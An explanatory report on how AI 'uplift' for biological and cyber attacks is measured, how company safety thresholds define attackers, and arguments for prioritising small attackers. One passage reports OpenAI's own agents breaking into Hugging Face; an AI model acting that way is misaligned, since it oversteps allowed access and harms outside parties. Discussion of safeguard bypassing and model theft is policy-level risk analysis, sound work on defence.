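# AI uplift for cyber and biological attacks, and why concern centres on small attackers

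## What uplift is and who might use it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks may help people attack computer networks or make biological weapons when they could not have done so alone. Researchers who study AI risk call this help uplift. AI companies test new models for it before release, and their safety rules, like much of the public debate, focus on how much a model would help individuals and small groups with little skill or money. Some critics of this focus think state weapons programmes and teams of experts deserve more attention, some worry about governments and companies that act openly and within the law, and others doubt that the danger is as large as the warnings suggest. Much of the disagreement depends on how a model's help is measured and who would receive it, both of which are easy to leave vague.

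### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools, such as a search engine, textbooks or online forums. A model that contains a lot of dangerous knowledge may therefore give little uplift if that knowledge is easy to find elsewhere.

An experiment at Amazon shows that a model can give expert-quality instruction without meeting a test for material uplift. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked 527 people with a little scientific training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased model and some used ordinary internet search. A third group wrote a plan with search on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing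 who had used the model. To pass the test, the model had to produce a statistically significant gain over search of at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Only the radiological plans passed, although the specialists judged the model's chemistry instruction to be of expert quality in 69% of cases. In at least one field, the model raised scores for one type of plan, new or revised, and lowered them for the other, so one figure may not describe a model's uplift even within a single subject.

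Organisations also use the word "uplift" differently, so two reports of it may describe different quantities. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK government's AI institute links it to harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, means the improvement of one model version over another.

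Measuring uplift also requires a baseline, the set of tools that the AI is compared with. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading developers, shows that the forum's members had not agreed on one. OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021 and Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, while Amazon and Meta used whatever was publicly available at the time of testing.

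The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured uplift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 in 100 novices (people without specialist training in the task) could complete a laboratory job with the tools of 2021, 8 could with the tools now free to anyone, including last year's AI models, and 10 could with a new model. The new model makes success five times as likely as in 2021, but raises it by only two percentage points over today's tools. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if the baseline improves along with the models, each release may look harmless while the total danger grows. A fixed year avoids that problem but becomes outdated, and a developer who keeps using it may withhold a model that adds nothing to what people already have. An earlier year is better for judging how much society needs to strengthen its defences, while current tools are better for judging whether withholding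 a particular model would make any difference.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) instead compared AI-assisted hackers with hackers who get no real benefit from AI. They had to model the second group largely on statistics from the previous two or three years, before most attackers had started using AI.

Clean baselines are becoming hard to find. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, points out that search engines now contain AI and that people in a control group can open a commercial chatbot after hours. If the AI helps them, the control group does better and the measured uplift is too small. Biology also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing a task and that written instructions convey poorly. Experts consulted by the Federation of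 American Scientists (2026) named it as one reason credible baselines are hard to set. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) therefore separates knowledge-based uplift, which shows in a better plan on paper, from uplift in laboratory work. The Amazon study measured only knowledge-based uplift.

### Raising the floor and raising the ceiling

AI can raise the floor, letting less skilled people do what only skilled people could do before, or raise the ceiling, letting the most skilled people do worse damage than anyone could before. In biology, a chatbot would raise the floor if it coached a science graduate through laboratory work that normally takes years of practice, while a specialised model would raise the ceiling if it helped an experienced virologist design a pathogen more dangerous than any known one. For cyber attacks, Murray and colleagues mention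 low-skilled criminals who use AI to write convincing phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) and, at the other end of the skill range, states that use it to develop more advanced malicious software.

Jonas Sandbrink drew the biological version of the distinction in 2023, linking the floor to general language models and the ceiling to specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that this division is becoming less clear, because AI agents (language models that write code and carry out multi-step tasks) can now operate the specialised tools. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven such agents at RAND and found that they could perform the first steps.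 A single product may therefore let novices use a specialist tool and let experts try far more designs than before. A developer who tested it only on novices would not measure its effect on experts.

Some harm fits neither heading because AI increases the number of attacks without adding attackers or making any single attack worse. For example, AI might let a competent fraudster send ten times as many emails.

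### The range of attackers

Potential makers of a biological weapon range from lone wolves to state-backed actors, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), which reports on a RAND study. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) divides that range into five classes.

| Attacker | People and skill | Facilities | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
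| Non-expert individuals | 1 to 5 people, none with more than an undergraduate degree | Basic set-up at home | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Highly skilled individuals | 1 to 5 people with relevant doctorates | Possibly a university laboratory | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of relevant doctorates | Moderately sophisticated | $1 million to $100 million |
| Moderately capable group | More than tens of doctorates, plausibly with state ties | Purpose-built | $10 million to $1 billion |
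| Highly capable group | World-class team, probably with state ties | State of the art | $100 million to $10 billion |

The first two rows are small attackers: individuals or small groups with little money, few staff and no state backing. The others are well-resourced attackers. Sources draw the boundary at the bottom of the table differently. Righetti counts a biology graduate as a non-expert, but the biological arm of the Amazon experiment was limited to people who had not finished a degree in the subject. For cyber attacks, Murray and colleagues borrow a five-step scale that classifies operations rather than people, from the amateur attempts of hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

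Skill and resources mostly rise together down the table, but they are separate scales. Highly skilled individuals have the same budget as the non-experts above them, but far more training and possibly access to a university laboratory. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters of 2001, was a scientist at a US Army laboratory with no organisation behind him. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect, had far more money but less skill. By the estimates that Righetti collects, it was worth at least half a billion dollars and spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, including chemical ones. South Africa spent about $30 million on its whole biological programme. Although the sect had some trained people, it evidently lacked the skill to make biological agents such as anthrax. It failed several times and turned to the nerve gas sarin instead.

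The difference matters because AI supplies knowledge much more readily than it supplies money or a laboratory. An AI that explains and corrects laboratory work would offer little to someone like Ivins but possibly a great deal to a group like Aum. Tests that model a novice with little money can miss a well-funded attacker who lacks expertise. The attacker in the Amazon study's biological scenario had $7,500 to spend, whereas the attacker in Anthropic's rule, as the Frontier Model Forum reports it, had funding and up to a year to spare but no expertise.

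Attackers also differ in what they want and what they stand to lose. A criminal gang wants money, which an epidemic would not bring in. A state wants an advantage over its rivals, and a disease that could spread back across its own border is a poor way to get one, although a government might still keep a biological weapon as a threat. A state also has territory, an economy and known leaders that an enemy can strike in return. The threat of retaliation does little to deter a lone attacker, if it is one who expects to die or hopes never to be identified. Hacking, by contrast, seldom provokes a military response, and governments do it routinely. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that groups associated with states already use AI tools in cyber operations.

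People who want to cause an epidemic appear to be very rare, and most of them would give up. Righetti estimates that in any year, about 0.3 in a million people with a laboratory biology doctorate would try to make a virus for that purpose, compared with about 0.03 in a million science and engineering graduates. Of those willing to put in a month of effort, he expects about a third to continue for three months and 8% for a year. He based these figures on case studies, surveys and his own judgement because there is almost no direct evidence.

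### A formula for comparing attackers

To set a lone graduate beside a state programme, risk analysts multiply four numbers. Murray and colleagues do so for cyber attacks, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an overview from a workshop on the subject, names the same four. For any class of attackers:

*expected harm per year = number of would-be attackers × chance that each tries in a given year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from a success*

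For hackers, who may strike many times a year, the second term becomes a number of attempts.

An attack has many steps, and in this kind of model it fails if any one of them fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Ten steps that each go right 80% of the time give an overall chance of about 11%. If AI raises every step to 90%, the overall chance rises to 35%, about three times as high. But if one step stays close to impossible, the overall chance stays close to zero however much AI helps with the other nine.

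Here is the whole formula at work. Every input is invented.

| | Would-be attackers | Chance each tries per year | Chance of success | Deaths from a success | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attackers without AI | 1,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Small attackers with AI | 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 1 million | 10,000 |
| States without AI | 5 | 0.1% | 50% | 10 million | 25,000 |
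| States with AI | 5 | 0.1% | 60% | 10 million | 30,000 |
| States with AI that also doubles the harm | 5 | 0.1% | 60% | 20 million | 60,000 |

An expected 1,000 deaths a year is a long-run average. Ten small attackers try each year and one attempt in ten thousand succeeds, so an attack that kills a million people happens about once in a thousand years. With AI, it happens about once in a century.

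In the first four rows, AI adds 9,000 expected deaths a year through small attackers and 5,000 through states, so it makes the greater difference through small attackers. States are still the greater danger overall, with 30,000 expected deaths against 10,000. Much of the argument over small attackers and states arises because some people are asking where AI adds more danger and others are asking where the total danger is greater.

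The last row reverses the first result. If AI also doubles the harm that a state can do, it adds 35,000 expected deaths through states, almost four times what it adds through small attackers. An increase in harm of about 13% would be enough to make the two additions equal. The result also depends on the yearly chance that a state uses its weapon, which nobody can measure to within a factor of two. If that chance is 0.2% instead of 0.1% and the harm stays at 10 million deaths, AI adds 10,000 expected deaths through states, slightly more than through small attackers.

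The formula also covers only deliberate attacks. It leaves out accidents such as the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union, which only a sizeable weapons programme could have caused. It can also lead people to vary one term and hold the others fixed, when AI could change all four. Murray and colleagues found that no single factor consistently drove the increase in risk across their nine cyber scenarios, although most of their estimates came from language models simulating experts.

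Righetti has put estimates into a longer version of the formula for individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic. He assumes that AI enables an extra ten in every hundred science and engineering graduates to build a virus as complex as influenza, that it also helps with planning the attack, and that the share of people without a doctorate who try doubles. The yearly chance of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimates of yearly deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These are fairly close to Righetti's figures, but his own 90% range for the 14,000 estimate is wide, from 1,200 to 305,000. He regards the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from such AI, because it covers only the spread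 of existing skills to more people and leaves out states, richer groups and any rise in the ceiling on what attackers can do.

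## How safety rules came to centre on low-skilled attackers

Righetti's estimate covers people working alone or in groups of up to five, who resemble the attackers that most AI companies put first in their safety rules. These rules set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a developer adds safeguards or tests further. Companies that name a biological attacker nearly always start with someone without specialist training or much money. Several also have a higher threshold for experts, and many cyber thresholds cover only what a model can do, not who would use it. The focus on small attackers is therefore strongest in biology and at the first threshold.

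### From Senate warnings to company rules

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. His concern was that AI would make less skilled attackers more capable. That November, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI safety summit and declared particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but did not specify which attackers they had in mind.

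The first company rules date from the same months. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In its statement for the Bletchley summit, OpenAI promised a similar document, the Preparedness Framework, which it published in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2025). At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such rules. Four more joined later, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had published theirs.

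In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum compared the biological thresholds of six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found that the thresholds, with slight variations, concerned whether a model, compared with other available resources, could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. The forum reported full consensus only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled attackers.

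This consensus among six companies covers only what all six included, so it does not mean they agreed that experts mattered less. The forum noted that several of them also had thresholds for people with relevant doctorates, who might work in small groups or in moderately resourced state programmes.

The forum also recommended using the threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards, because good advice does not give an attacker a laboratory or dangerous materials. Every company required the uplift to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but the forum found no shared definition of these words. Two developers could therefore get the same test results and reach opposite decisions. Amazon's later experiment was one attempt to quantify "material" uplift.

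### What the biological thresholds require

Most of these companies have since revised their rules. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* date from April 2026, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* dates from May. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed the policies of twelve developers in April 2026, when Microsoft's rules still dated from February 2025. The table gives each company's threshold for its least skilled or least resourced attacker.

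| Company and date of wording | Attacker named | Skill assumed | Baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Individuals or groups | Basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | None stated | Obtaining or making, and deploying, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophe |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | "Novice" actors | Basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
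| Google, April 2026 | Low to medium resourced actors | None stated | No generative AI | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta, April 2026 | Small cells | Low or moderate | Existing tools, without general-purpose AI | Success at complex chemical or biological work, or greater harm from an otherwise minor attack |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Low-skilled actor | Low, without further definition | None stated | Developing and delivering a known weapon |

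OpenAI's wording is the same as in 2025. Anthropic still describes people with basic scientific training, but it has dropped its 2023 baseline and removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the threshold. Google has widened its description of the attacker from "low-resourced" to "low to medium resourced" and added an earlier warning level for the same people, covering significant but not severe harm. Meta has lowered its threshold from whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which METR records as its 2025 test, to whether the model could "substantially contribute" to one.

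Google defines its attacker by resources and OpenAI by skill, so the two definitions cover different people. A trained microbiologist with little money fits Google's threshold but isn't the novice OpenAI describes. A wealthy group with no trained biologists could fit OpenAI's threshold but might have too much money to fit Google's.

The choice of which weapons to guard against also puts the focus on small attackers. OpenAI designs its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. It explains that a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, specialised equipment and classified knowledge, and that nobody outside a classified setting can fully study its development. Those barriers stop individuals much more effectively than they stop states.

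OpenAI has also been rewriting its main rules, the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it said the framework was still the foundation of its approach and that the newer document applied parts of it to legal requirements. By August it was revising the framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and its model Astra had come close to the highest cyber threshold. The revision was therefore prompted by what models had done or could do themselves, rather than by new evidence about novices. The same concern shapes *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 2026 account of its safeguards. OpenAI contains models in closed test environments during research, tests and monitors their behaviour when its own staff use them, and protects against misuse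 by outsiders at the third stage, public release.

### Thresholds for experts and states

Eight of the twelve developers in Zhang's survey describe a biological attacker, and all eight include someone with little skill or limited resources. Five of the eight (Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the coding company Magic) also have a threshold for experts or expert teams. The other four of the twelve, Cohere, Naver, Nvidia and xAI, describe no biological attacker.

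Microsoft and OpenAI rank help for experts differently. Microsoft's rules, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes them, rate a model as medium risk if it gives some assistance to an expert working on a known threat, and as high risk if it gives meaningful uplift to an expert on a novel threat or to someone with a general science education on a known one. OpenAI places a model that lowers barriers for experts in the lowest of three tiers, along with models that are barely more useful than a search engine. Help for experts reaches the top tier only if it enables a highly dangerous novel threat.

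METR notes that OpenAI, under its earlier rules, classed the models o1-preview and o1-mini as medium risk because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. The same ability would apparently now fall in the lowest tier.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025, a model that reaches the "High" threshold, which in biology concerns novices, cannot be released without sufficient safeguards. The "Critical" threshold, which covers experts creating novel threats, requires safeguards during development as well. Because "High" is the lower threshold, novice uplift holds up a release first. OpenAI has also treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

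Anthropic's rules named state programmes for a time. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift the weapons work of moderately resourced states. Its examples of such uplift were designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes and dramatically reducing technical barriers. By February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had this ability. The company rewrote the whole policy that month, and by April its example of an attacker was "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", with no mention of states.

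A further revision in May changed the test itself. In the July text, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to develop and deploy a novel weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Such a team might have millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading universities. The weapon must also be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The baseline is what the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

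A model that greatly speeds up a state's production of a known agent could have crossed the state-programme threshold under the 2025 wording. Under the July 2026 wording, that help would not cross the expert threshold, because the agent is not novel, or the first threshold, which concerns people with basic training. The gap may matter little in practice, since a model that good would probably also help less skilled people and so cross the first threshold. Anthropic's stated reason for the May revision was to track the threat of concern better. A team of the kind Anthropic describes could still work for a state, but the company no longer has to judge what a model would add to a state programme.

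Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against users backed by the most powerful states when an AI could automate the work of whole research teams. It also recommends controls on a developer's own employees, including the chief executive.

Meta considers both state and non-state attackers and separates high-skill from low-skill ones. Besides small cells, its scenarios include a well-resourced group of skilled people producing a high-impact agent and a group with extensive resources developing a novel one. A model that could substantially contribute to any of these scenarios counts as high risk, so Meta's rules treat uplift for experts the same way as uplift for novices. The expert scenarios were already in the 2025 rules.

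However, Meta restricts its scenarios to "net new" outcomes, meaning those the attacker could not achieve at that scale or cost without general-purpose AI. This excludes much of what an established state programme can already do. The scenarios therefore cover states mainly where AI would make their work cheaper or faster, or produce something new.

### How the assumed attacker determines the safeguards

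A threshold written for novices can also protect against more skilled people. Many developers use classifiers, separate programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous requests, and a classifier can block a professor's request as readily as a student's. But some safeguards work better against novices than experts. For biology, OpenAI says it trains its models to give the general public high-level insights that support expert understanding, while withholding enough detail "to prevent novice misuse". This may not stop an expert, who may be able to use the insights without the missing detail.

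The assumed attacker matters even more for protecting a model against theft, because anyone who obtains its trained parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards. Google recommends fairly modest security for models that cross its biological threshold. It reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to steal it with the skill of a cybercrime syndicate, which is level three on RAND's five-level scale. Anthropic made a similar argument in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders, including those working for a state, from the attackers that its security standard had to stop. Its first biological threshold concerned large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought they were more likely to do this by bypassing the safeguards than by stealing the model.

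This reasoning holds as long as whoever steals the model is also the one who uses it in an attack. A state could steal a model for its own use, but a capable thief could also publish it, giving small attackers access too. Google accepts that a leak could be highly damaging, but has to weigh that danger against the cost of stronger security.

For its expert threshold, Anthropic recommends much stronger protection, roughly the fourth level on RAND's scale, which is meant to withstand the standard operations of leading hacking institutions. It recommends this for the whole industry and does not commit to meeting it alone. It plans to extend at least its existing protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats.

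### Cyber thresholds

The cyber thresholds are less uniform. OpenAI's 2025 "High" threshold, quoted in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, did not specify a type of attacker. A model met it if it removed obstacles to larger cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws. The 2026 version specifies that this uplift goes to "small organizations". The phrase describes size rather than skill, so it could include a very competent criminal gang.

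OpenAI defines its top cyber threshold by what a model can do, without reference to an attacker. A model meets it if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that in September 2026 Astra became the first model the company placed at this level. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

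Google's threshold also does not specify the attacker. It depends only on whether a model gives enough uplift with high-impact cyber attacks to add expected harm at severe scale. Google mentions that well-resourced states might steal such a model, but judges that automated defence and social adaptation make costlier security unwarranted.

Meta describes its cyber scenarios in terms of money, effort and time. One involves breaching a network with security typical of its kind, for much less money or effort than it would take without advanced AI. Another involves large-scale fraud, and a third involves software flaws that would take teams of human experts at least a month to find. Those experts are a benchmark for the model's work, not the people expected to misuse it.

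Some developers specify the attacker. According to Zhang's survey, Amazon names a moderately skilled person with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking, and Microsoft's levels range from a low-skilled actor to a well-resourced expert. Magic gives the most detail, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power who would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although the company kept its Mythos model from public release because of the model's hacking ability.

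One likely reason for the difference from biology is that a model can carry out a cyber attack itself. If it can do so from start to finish, the user's skill matters much less, and a threshold based on the model's ability covers both novices and states. OpenAI also leaves the attacker out of its biology threshold for a model that could run the full cycle of making a biological threat through connected laboratory equipment. Such a threshold shows when a model has become dangerous, but not which attackers gain the most from it.

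### What the law requires

Two sets of rules, both quoted by METR, now require some developers to define thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

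Neither passage specifies a type of attacker, so a developer could satisfy this part of the rules with a threshold for novices, one for state programmes, or one that doesn't mention users.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of rules. The framework's definitions are broader than its thresholds. It counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. For cyber attacks and for biological and other weapons, it includes both lowering the barriers to entry for "malicious actors" (the floor) and increasing the impact they can achieve (the ceiling). These definitions cover attackers with any level of skill or backing. OpenAI narrows the focus to novices only when it turns the definition for biology into tiers.

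How much harm a rule requires also affects which attackers it covers. A small group might kill more than 50 people with a known agent, whereas few groups could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19, the level Anthropic's expert threshold uses. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, and a separate document addresses California's definition.

### Describing attackers more precisely

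Even companies that name an attacker often leave the description vague. Zhang points out that labels such as "low-skilled", "well-resourced" and "expert" can mean different things to different developers, which makes their tests hard to compare. The label also affects how to run a test. Success in one of a hundred attempts may be enough for an attacker with a year and plenty of money, but not for one who can make only five.

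Zhang proposes describing each attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has several levels, drawn from research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. A developer would complete the profile before testing a model so that it could not choose the attacker after seeing the results, much as medical researchers specify their analysis before a trial begins. The profile would show, for example, whether a company's novice had money and time, as Anthropic's did in 2025. The scheme would not settle which profiles to test, so a developer could describe a novice in detail and still never test how much its model helps an expert.

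Zhang considers such profiles especially urgent for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. After release, developers cannot recall these models or monitor their use, and users can remove the safeguards, so a mistaken assumption about attackers is hard to correct. But major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published little about the attackers they expect.

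## The case for putting small attackers first

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei explains why he still worries about the less skilled attackers he described to the Senate in 2023. He argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that so far only a few highly trained people have had the ability. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't release a plague. He fears that AI will give the ability to people who already have the motive.

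He says he is probably more worried about larger and more established actors using AI to seize power than about small attackers. The case for putting small attackers first concerns only mass death or disruption that a person could cause with AI and could not have caused before. It combines several arguments, some much stronger than others.

### Motive without skill

Amodei suspects that ability and motive are negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and so has a lot to lose. There are rare exceptions, such as Ivins and the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who sent bombs through the post and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. An AI system could coach an average person through a long and difficult process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer fix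 a computer. A loner would then have a virologist's ability without the training and career that usually come with it.

Amodei takes the idea from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned about 25 years ago that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let individuals cause mass destruction, because these technologies don't require large facilities or rare materials.

Righetti's estimates of who would try to start an epidemic point the other way. The share who would try each year is about ten times as high among people with a laboratory biology doctorate as among science and engineering graduates, and lowest among everyone else he counts. The two views are compatible if people seldom attempt what they think is beyond them, because the low figures for the less skilled would then partly reflect a lack of confidence. Righetti's assumption that AI doubles the rate among people without a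 doctorate allows for this, but nobody has the data to check that figure. Doubling could be far too low if many people have the motive and lack only the means, or too high if an interest in biological weapons mostly comes with training in biology.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who could use AI for a biological attack may not want to. The attacker might catch the disease, could not easily choose the victims, and would get none of the military-style drama that attracts many violent people. The attack would also take months of careful work, and most disturbed individuals lack the patience for that. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection" because motives change and ideological terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, have spent a long time preparing attacks.

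The point about patience depends on how long the work takes, and AI might shorten it. By Righetti's estimates of how long people would persist, roughly four times as many would finish if the work took three months instead of a year, even if nobody's motives changed.

### Where AI adds most

States with weapons programmes already employ virologists and hackers, so an AI system that explains the basics of either field gives them little. Righetti chose to study lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to make a difference. He chose epidemics because few other attacks could kill more than 100,000 people. He limits groups to five people, which excludes Aum Shinrikyo, and also leaves out anyone who takes direction from a state or a terrorist organisation.

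He identifies three technical barriers that make such an attack very unlikely at present. The attacker must identify a virus that would spread, obtain materials and work for months without being noticed, and master laboratory skills that people normally learn from a mentor. Many of the experts he interviewed thought no single barrier stops every attempt, and compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Removing one barrier may change little if the others hold, but removing several multiplies the risk.

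Righetti then estimates how many people could make a virus in a laboratory, with and without an AI system coaching them.

| Group | Approximate number of people | Could do it without AI | Could do it with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology doctorates | 150,000 | 20% | 40% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% |

He estimates that 89,000 people could succeed without AI and 981,000 with it, after excluding those the authorities would stop. AI doubles the share of biologists who are capable, but there are so few biologists that most of the added risk comes from the other two groups. His reviewers' median estimate of the yearly chance of a lone-attacker epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, somewhat below his own figures.

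One of his results weakens the case for concentrating on novices. If AI also helps attackers identify a suitable virus, his estimate for lone attackers rises from 14,000 expected deaths a year to 50,000, although the range runs from 3,000 to almost a million. That increase is three times the one from coaching in planning and laboratory work. Finding a new virus of this kind is hard even for experts, so the ability behind the largest increase would also help a professional team. A test of whether a novice can follow a laboratory procedure would not detect that ability.

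The estimate also can't show whether AI adds more danger through lone attackers than through states. Righetti says that misuse of AI by states needs separate analysis. An argument based on what a person lacks applies only to AI's help with things others can already do. Even if a state's scientists have little use for an AI tutor, they may gain a lot from a system that does original research.

### Small chances across many people

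Amodei argues that such attackers are worth worrying about even if they are rare, because the motive has to lead to an attack only once. He doubts that anyone will attack as soon as it becomes possible, but he worries about the total risk across millions of people over several years.

The arithmetic is simple. If *N* people are able to carry out an attack and each has an independent chance *p* of doing so successfully in a given year, then:

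*chance of at least one attack in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

When the result is small, it is close to *N × p*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each capable person has a one in ten million chance of carrying out an attack each year. With 1,000 capable people, the world can expect an attack about once in 10,000 years. With a million, the chance of at least one attack is about 10% a year and 63% over a decade, although no individual has become more dangerous. The number of states can't grow this way.

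The philosopher Nick Bostrom built a general theory on the same reasoning in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In one of his thought experiments, nuclear weapons are easy to make from everyday materials. Governments could not watch everyone closely enough to stop people using them, and any large population would include a few people who wanted to cause mass destruction whatever happened to them as a result. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual", and they become a decisive threat only when the means of mass destruction are easy to get.

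Bostrom's argument is conditional, and does not establish that AI-assisted biology is a black ball. It also covers powerful states, which in one of his cases destroy civilisation because a new weapon gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. The remedy he considers for small attackers, close surveillance of whole populations, would give governments great power, and he acknowledges that this has its own dangers.

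Adding up small chances also makes the answer depend on the chance per person, which nobody can observe. In the example above, if that chance is one in a billion instead of one in ten million, a million capable people produce an attack about once in a thousand years. No survey or case study could show which chance is correct. There is some evidence that such people exist. The think tank CNAS (2024) found that lone wolves, terrorists and apocalyptic groups had repeatedly attempted biological attacks, with limited success because such weapons are hard to make and use. This supports the assumption that the apocalyptic residual exists, but not any particular estimate of its size.

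### Blocking and deterring

States have reasons for restraint, such as fear of retaliation, that a suicidal loner lacks. CNAS judged in 2024 that states were unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, though the US State Department had concerns about North Korea, Iran, Russia and China.

In an August 2026 study led by Steph Guerra, RAND used this difference to choose defences. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises the result. The team sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources to a "near-peer" state whose AI and biological research is close to that of the United States. It then assessed which attackers defenders could disrupt, by cutting off information and materials, and which they could deter. Disruption may stop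 a lone person with little training, but it mostly fails against state programmes, which defenders have to deter instead. Ideologically driven groups outside government tend to be fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

The study proposes nine defences in overlapping layers, so that an attacker who gets past one may fail at another. Axios describes their aims as managing access to dangerous information, disrupting the supply of materials, detecting signs of misuse early and deterring attacks. For biological data, Guerra favours tiered access that would reserve the most dangerous datasets for legitimate scientists. The RAND team also wants AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to pool their warning signs, because a pattern may be visible only in the combined data. The team counts preparation for outbreaks as deterrence too, because a country that can contain a disease quickly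 gives an attacker less reason to release one. Guerra (2026) makes the same point in her own name in *Newly created viruses are a warning*.

This trade-off gives AI companies a good reason to start with small attackers. Refusing to answer dangerous questions is a form of blocking, so companies can use it against people whom threats of retaliation don't deter. Armies, intelligence agencies and diplomats are better placed to deter states. But this division of labour works poorly against a group that expects or welcomes the end of the world and has money and staff like Aum Shinrikyo's, because it could buy its way past many obstacles and would have little fear of punishment.

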